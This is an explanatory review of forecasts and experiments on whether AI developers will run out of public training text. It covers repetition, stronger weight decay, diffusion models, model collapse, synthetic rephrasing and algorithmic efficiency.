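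The guess of 60 comes from Vladimir Nesov's comment on backslashN's post. It allows for mixtures of experts, for which the best ratio may be higher than 20. The ratios for DeepSeek and Qwen count only active parameters. Even Qwen's ratio would have required only about half of the effective stock, and Anthropic would have had little reason to copy it in its most capable models. Nesov also noted that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

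Other data from the same disclosure suggest that developers can improve models without much more text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after their initial training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Kaplan attributed such gains to reinforcement learning. If developers can improve models more with reinforcement learning than with longer runs on web text, datasets may keep growing more slowly than the forecast assumed, even with plenty of text left.

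### What could shrink or enlarge the supply

Halving the effective stock would bring full use forward by the time it takes dataset size to double, which is nine and a half months at the forecast's growth rate. Doubling the stock would delay full use by the same amount. A rough estimate of a change in supply is therefore enough to judge how much it matters.

The stock of usable text could shrink as websites block crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. *The Data Wall* (2026), an online chapter, cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that found a sharp fall in the text open to crawlers. According to figures it cites from the internet company Cloudflare, growth in AI crawling fell from 32% in April 2025 to 4% that July, as more publishers blocked it. These secondhand figures are weak evidence about the stock, because crawling could slow for other reasons and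 the growth rate doesn't show how much text became unavailable. Even blocking half of all usable text would move the forecast by less than a year, and developers may still have copies they collected earlier. The loss in quality could be more serious if the best-edited sites were the most likely to block crawlers.

AI-written pages are harder to account for, since the estimate based on Google's index counts pages regardless of who wrote them. Villalobos and colleagues cited a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is nearly 50 trillion tokens a year, between a tenth and a quarter of what people were uploading, though much of it presumably stayed in private conversations. If models had written all of the growth in the usable stock since 2024, the human-written stock in 2028 would be about a third smaller than forecast, even at the highest assumed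 growth rate of 10% a year. It would then be fully used about five months earlier. AI text could do more harm by making good human writing harder to find.

The estimate leaves out private text on social media and messaging apps, which could delay full use by about a year and a half. But using it would violate people's privacy, and competing companies control different parts of it. Paying people to write more is possible but expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

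Estimates of how much training data images and video could provide depend on how many text tokens each image or second of video is counted as. Villalobos and colleagues assumed about 30 and concluded that the existing stock of images and video would not change the forecast much. In a later report, Epoch AI examined data scarcity, power, chip production and delays within the computing process as possible limits on scaling to 2030. According to The Decoder, Epoch found data to be the most uncertain of these limits and estimated that images, video and audio could triple the available supply. Tripling the supply would delay full use by about 15 months.

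### Reports that text runs out in 2026

Some accounts present the early end of Epoch AI's range as its prediction. The headline of the web article *AI training data runs out 2026* does this, although the text gives the full range of 2026 to 2032. *The Data Wall* makes a different mistake by attributing to Epoch AI a projection that high-quality public text would run out before 2026. That matches the 2022 forecast, which Epoch replaced two years later.

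In May 2026, Epoch AI's page for the forecast still gave the June 2024 figures. In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025) wrote in its summary of a new report, *AI in 2030*, that scaling was likely to continue until 2030.

Well-known figures in the industry have made stronger claims. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk as saying that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the world has reached "peak data". For Musk's claim to be true in Epoch AI's sense of full use, there would have to have been a training run of about 300 trillion tokens, roughly nine times as many as DeepSeek used for its largest model of 2026.

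## Experiments on training when new text is scarce

Once developers have used all public text, they could train on it again, change how models learn from it, or have models write new text. Researchers test these options by training small models on a limited amount of text and measuring their loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

### Repeating the same text

Epoch AI's allowance for repeated passes comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, and varied how much of the text was new. One of the largest models trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

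The researchers described the value of repetition as an effective dataset size, meaning the amount of new text that would give the same loss in a single pass:

effective size = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. When R is small, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. Repeated tokens are worth less as R grows, and no number of passes can make the text worth more than about 16 times its actual size.

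| Passes | Effective size, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| no limit | 16 |

Epoch AI's cap of five corresponds to between five and six passes.

The formula leaves out the harm that too much repetition can do. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. Its loss fell until the sixteenth pass and then rose for the rest of the 100-pass run, as the model memorised the text.

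*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition more directly, by comparing repeated runs with runs of the same model on new text. In models of up to 361 million parameters, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a new one on the second pass. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes when the model processed 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. At those points, the repeated text was worth about as much as three times the amount of new text in the first case and five and a half times in the second. Epoch AI's multipliers, typically three and at most five, therefore look reasonable for small models.

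Larger models may benefit less from repeated text. Chai and Xiong found that, with the training text fixed at one billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to four for a 2-billion-parameter model. The best number barely changed when the amount of distinct text grew along with the model. A developer who had run out of public text would be in the fixed case, able to enlarge the model but not the supply of text.

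Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, also expect the best number of passes to fall. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, and extrapolate that four passes are best only for models of about 3 billion parameters with close to the compute-optimal amount of text. They found that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, whereas Chai and Xiong found the opposite. Qin and colleagues inferred the values from a fitted formula, while Chai and Xiong measured them directly. When Chai and Xiong used a fitted formula on their own runs, the trend they had measured disappeared, so their direct measurements are probably more reliable. Both teams' models were less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

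### Spending more compute on a fixed dataset

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, adding passes over the text or parameters eventually made the model worse, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. The best strength for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as models grew, and the best single model matched what the ordinary method would achieve with 2.09 times as much text.

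Combining the predictions of five separately trained models raised the saving to 3.75 times. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The ordinary method in this comparison already used repeated passes, so the saving is in addition to any from repetition. If a 3.75-fold saving carried over to the largest models, it would offset about a year and a half of dataset growth at 2.4 times a year.

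The full method would be hard to scale up because it needs so much compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every distinct token, 140 times the compute-optimal ratio. With 100 trillion distinct tokens, a model with the same ratio would have 700 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes over the data, as Kim and colleagues did with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, would take about 3 × 10^30 operations, more than 6,000 times as many as Grok 4's training run. Developers of the largest models could use stronger weight decay and a few more passes much sooner than they could copy the full method.

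Kim and colleagues also reported a 17.5-fold saving in data when they trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematics. A combination of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. But the larger run used an earlier team's settings. On the 4 billion tokens, simply updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the apparent saving comes from better settings.

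Another approach is to train a masked diffusion model, which fills in randomly hidden tokens, whereas an ordinary model predicts the next token. The hidden tokens vary, so the model gets a different exercise each time it returns to the same text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each type on 25 million to 100 million tokens. For diffusion models, repeated text was nearly as good as new text for about 100 passes, compared with four for ordinary models. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 passes, lower than the 3.71 that the best ordinary model reached after 50. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model also overtook a matching ordinary model after about 150 passes over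 10 billion tokens of Python code.

Much of this advantage seems to come from poor settings for the ordinary models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two types with both the usual and much stronger weight decay. Their results for 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens were:

| Model type | Loss, usual weight decay | Loss, strong weight decay |
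|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the diffusion model lost its lead. Its reported loss was 0.06 higher, but this doesn't show that it was worse, because the loss reported for diffusion models is an upper limit on their true loss. Results were similar for models about half as large and about 2.5 times as large.

Hiding tokens still helped ordinary models, though. Xu and colleagues trained them on partly masked text as well as the original, and the gain was worth about 1.3 times as much data, on top of strong weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes most of diffusion's data efficiency to randomly dropping tokens. Chen and colleagues got their best result by replacing some tokens with random ones, training partly on reversed text, and sometimes training the model to predict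 a token further ahead. Together these changes cut the lowest loss from 4.015 to 3.805.

Diffusion models would also need an enormous amount of compute to catch up with autoregressive models on all public text. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' fit, ten times as much text raises the compute at which diffusion catches up by a factor of about 150. For 100 trillion distinct tokens, that gives 5 × 10^32 operations, a million times Grok 4's total. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from datasets of at most 100 million tokens. Ni and colleagues' diffusion model overtook its autoregressive counterpart with about a seventieth of the compute that the same formula gives for its dataset. But even a seventieth of the figure for all public text is over 10,000 times Grok 4's compute.

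### Larger models on all public text

Epoch AI's estimate of how far larger models could make up for a fixed 300 trillion tokens starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that no model could avoid. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to training runs. If D is fixed, enlarging the model shrinks A/N^α towards zero but leaves B/D^β unchanged.

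The gain is limited because a larger model reduces only one of the two terms that make up the avoidable loss. As a simplification, suppose both exponents are one third, close to the fitted values, and the two terms are equal in a compute-optimal model. An infinitely large model would then remove half of the avoidable loss. Achieving the same reduction by halving both terms would take eight times the parameters and eight times the text, or 64 times the compute. This is close to the hundredfold limit that Villalobos and colleagues calculated.

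That limit may be too optimistic, because it comes from a formula in which a shortage of text harms small and large models equally. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with 100 million to 400 million tokens, the shortage harmed larger models more. If that also happens with trillions of tokens, the benefit of larger models would level off sooner.

### Text written by models

Training on generated text can gradually erase rare content. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the fact, in which case a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn it. Each further generation can lose more in the same way, and real models also add errors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively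 generated data* (Nature, 2024).

In one experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained a 125-million-parameter model from Meta on text that the previous version had written. Performance fell over the generations, and the output became more repetitive and contained strange errors. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers are more likely to add generated text to their old data than to throw the old data away. The researchers trained successive models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Loss rose when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Loss also rose when they replaced the data with a fully generated dataset as large as the combined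 one, so the larger amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

They also proved that, in a simple linear model, the error stays bounded if the data accumulates. If each generation's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the nth round adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error.

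This is good evidence against the worst outcome, at least while developers keep their human-written text. It doesn't show that generated text can make models better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether accumulating data preserves the variety of human writing. In a similar test with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

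Rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a web page as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers, for example, keeps generated text closer to human sources. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters at Meta. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text. The web text was unfiltered, so developers who already filter their data should expect a smaller gain. Generated text was also less useful to larger models.

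Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much synthetic text can reduce the need for human text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million real tokens and up to 32 rephrased versions of each document. This had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting each document into pieces, and inserting generated explanations of how one piece leads to the next, raised the figure to 1.80. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the synthetic text, and Meta had trained it on far more than 200 million tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge outside the small dataset, although the researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation. A developer that had already used all public text would have no model trained on more text to generate its synthetic data.

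Qin and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that rephrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters. But Moonshot reports that rephrasing helped an early version of Kimi K2, a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained the early version further on the same source text in three different ways and tested each result on factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original, 27.4% after ten passes over one rephrased version, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rephrased versions. This test is more relevant to large models than any of the small experiments, but it measures only the recall of facts. Moonshot rephrased each collection at most twice for the final training run.

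Rephrasing could also make more of the web usable. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), replacing half of the high-quality training text with rephrased low-quality text improved test results by 1.17 points. Epoch AI assumed that most web text was too poor to use, so a method that made much of it usable could increase the stock severalfold. Nobody has shown this with trillions of tokens.

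### Answers that a computer can check

Generated data works best when software can check the output. A program can run code against tests, check the answer to a calculation, or verify each step of a formal proof. Developers can generate many attempts and keep only the correct ones, which stops errors from building up over successive models. Google's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples, according to Villalobos and colleagues. No comparable test exists for a history essay, so success in mathematics and code doesn't show that generated prose could replace human prose.

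Reinforcement learning uses such checks during training to make the model's successful attempts more likely. Its training data is hard to measure as a number of distinct data points. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and each attempt is 5,000 tokens long. The dataset could be counted as 10,000 problems, 640,000 attempts or 3.2 billion tokens.

Epoch AI counts every timestep of play in datasets for games, which suggests counting all 3.2 billion tokens here. The tokens are distinct because the model wrote each attempt afresh, but they use up none of the public text. The model may also learn little from much of the text it generated, because a 5,000-token attempt can receive just a single grade of right or wrong.

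### Saving compute and saving data

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold each year. Villalobos and colleagues cited an older estimate of 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.3.

These gains don't directly reduce the amount of text needed. Developers can reduce training compute by cutting either parameters or tokens. A mixture of experts saves on parameters but doesn't need less text. It may even increase demand for text, because a developer can process more tokens for the same money. Some methods save text by using more compute. For example, combining five models means training all five, and Xu and colleagues' masking method processes each batch twice.

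If a sixfold yearly gain came equally from needing fewer parameters and less text, the text needed for a given performance would fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. That would almost exactly cancel the growth in datasets that Epoch AI's forecast assumes. If the gain came entirely from using fewer parameters, it would save no text. Villalobos and colleagues did not know how much of past progress came from using data better, and a yearly rate can't be calculated from the small experiments on fixed datasets.
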